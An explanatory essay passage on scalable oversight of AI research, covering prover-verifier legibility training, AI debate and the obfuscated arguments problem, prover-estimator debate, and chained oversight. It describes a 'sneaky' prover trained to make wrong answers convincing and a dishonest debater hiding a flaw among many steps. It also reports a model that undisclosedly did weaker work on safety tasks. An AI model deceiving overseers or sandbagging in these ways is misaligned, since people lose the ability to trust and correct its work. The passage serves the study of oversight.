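METR's staff could read the evidence and question the people who had produced it, but they were still unsure how to interpret it. Everyone else had to rely on METR's conclusions. Little of this difficulty came from mathematics that people couldn't learn. Oversight of AI research can therefore fail for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy and ambiguous data, well before anyone builds 20 layers of new theory. Some of these problems are also easier to solve than people's inability to learn a new field in a week, since a law could require companies to show evidence to outside reviewers.

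### Can AI explain AI?

Borretti expects AI to become a better teacher than any person, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts showed that people can learn some machine discoveries. If an AI can also explain its research, reviewers might not need to work everything out themselves. But an explanation can be persuasive without being correct, so reviewers need explanations that help them tell good research from bad.

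#### Training a model to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether training can make a model's reasoning more legible, meaning easier for a person to follow and check. Using school mathematics problems with known answers, they first trained a model only to get the right answer. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as judging solutions from before the training.

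They then trained two models together. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover scored well by getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution and became harder to fool.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge too, although the prover had trained only against a small model. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a small model can stand in for a human reader during training. But a model trained to be both correct and easy to check gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only to be correct. If ordinary training raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, the legible version would reach about 70. Companies in a race might not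 be willing to give up the extra accuracy.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The same process can therefore produce clear explanations or convincing false ones, depending on which the developers reward. The developers could tell which to reward in school mathematics by looking up the correct answers, but they often couldn't do this for research that nobody understands.

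#### Debate and hidden mistakes

When there is no answer key, a person can judge between two AI systems that argue for opposite conclusions. The hope is that exposing a lie will be easier than defending one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges had not read. Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Language models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent without a debate.

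In that experiment, a short quotation could often settle the question, but a long technical argument may not contain any passage that does. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can argue for a false conclusion in so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows there must be a mistake but cannot find it.

For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, which makes it too hard to factorise with publicly known methods. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. To support this, the debater splits the possible divisors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these million statements is false. The honest debater has run the fast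 test and knows that the conclusion is wrong, but cannot say which range to examine.

In this case, the judge could run the fast test too. In unfamiliar research there might be no such test, and the honest debater might have reasons that the judge could not follow. The judge also can't adopt a rule that a debater loses whenever the opponent says there is a mistake somewhere, because an honest debater with a long and correct argument would then lose to anyone who said so.

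#### Estimating instead of pointing

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, but does not have to find the mistake. The prover must then choose a step and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step alone.

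In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor. Over a million ranges, that adds up to one expected divisor, so these estimates are consistent with being certain that the number isn't prime. To win, the prover has to identify a range where the estimate is wrong, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the divisor is either. The honest side therefore no longer has to do all the searching when the argument is dishonest.

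Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of game with about as much computing as its opponent if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if very small changes to the probabilities of its steps have little effect on its conclusion. The argument about the 600-digit number is unstable because a change of one in a million at every step is enough to reverse its conclusion. Many mathematical proofs are also unstable, since one false step can invalidate them.

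Formal proof can help with those arguments, because Lean can check a million exact steps. But it cannot weigh evidence. Several independent pieces of evidence might give a stable argument about questions such as whether customers' requests resemble the training data, or whether an experiment supports an assumption. For the file assistant, Lean could check the theorem while debaters argued about its assumptions.

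The result about debate is a theorem within a model, so Sahai's warning applies. The theorem assumes that the two AI systems play the game well. Training might instead produce debaters that exploit the judge's habits, or that both miss the same problem.

#### Using one AI to oversee the next

If people cannot judge a very advanced system directly, they might use a system they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed in four games when the last system was 400 points stronger than the first on a general rating of ability.

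| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. These results come from simple games and a curve fitted to them, so they don't predict how well oversight would work in a laboratory. Debate did much better than the other methods but still succeeded only about half the time. A company that wanted to rely on such a chain would need better methods or smaller steps.

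AI reviewers may have weaknesses that people do not notice. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. A reviewer with this fault might write a clear, plausible report that leaves out the most important problem.

People can test an AI reviewer by planting mistakes in research they already understand and counting how many it finds. If it finds 95 out of 100, they have some reason to trust it with similar research. They can't plant mistakes in a field that nobody has learned, so they would have to assume the reviewer is as reliable there as it is on familiar research. Human specialists who kept learning parts of the new field could check that assumption on a little more of it each year.
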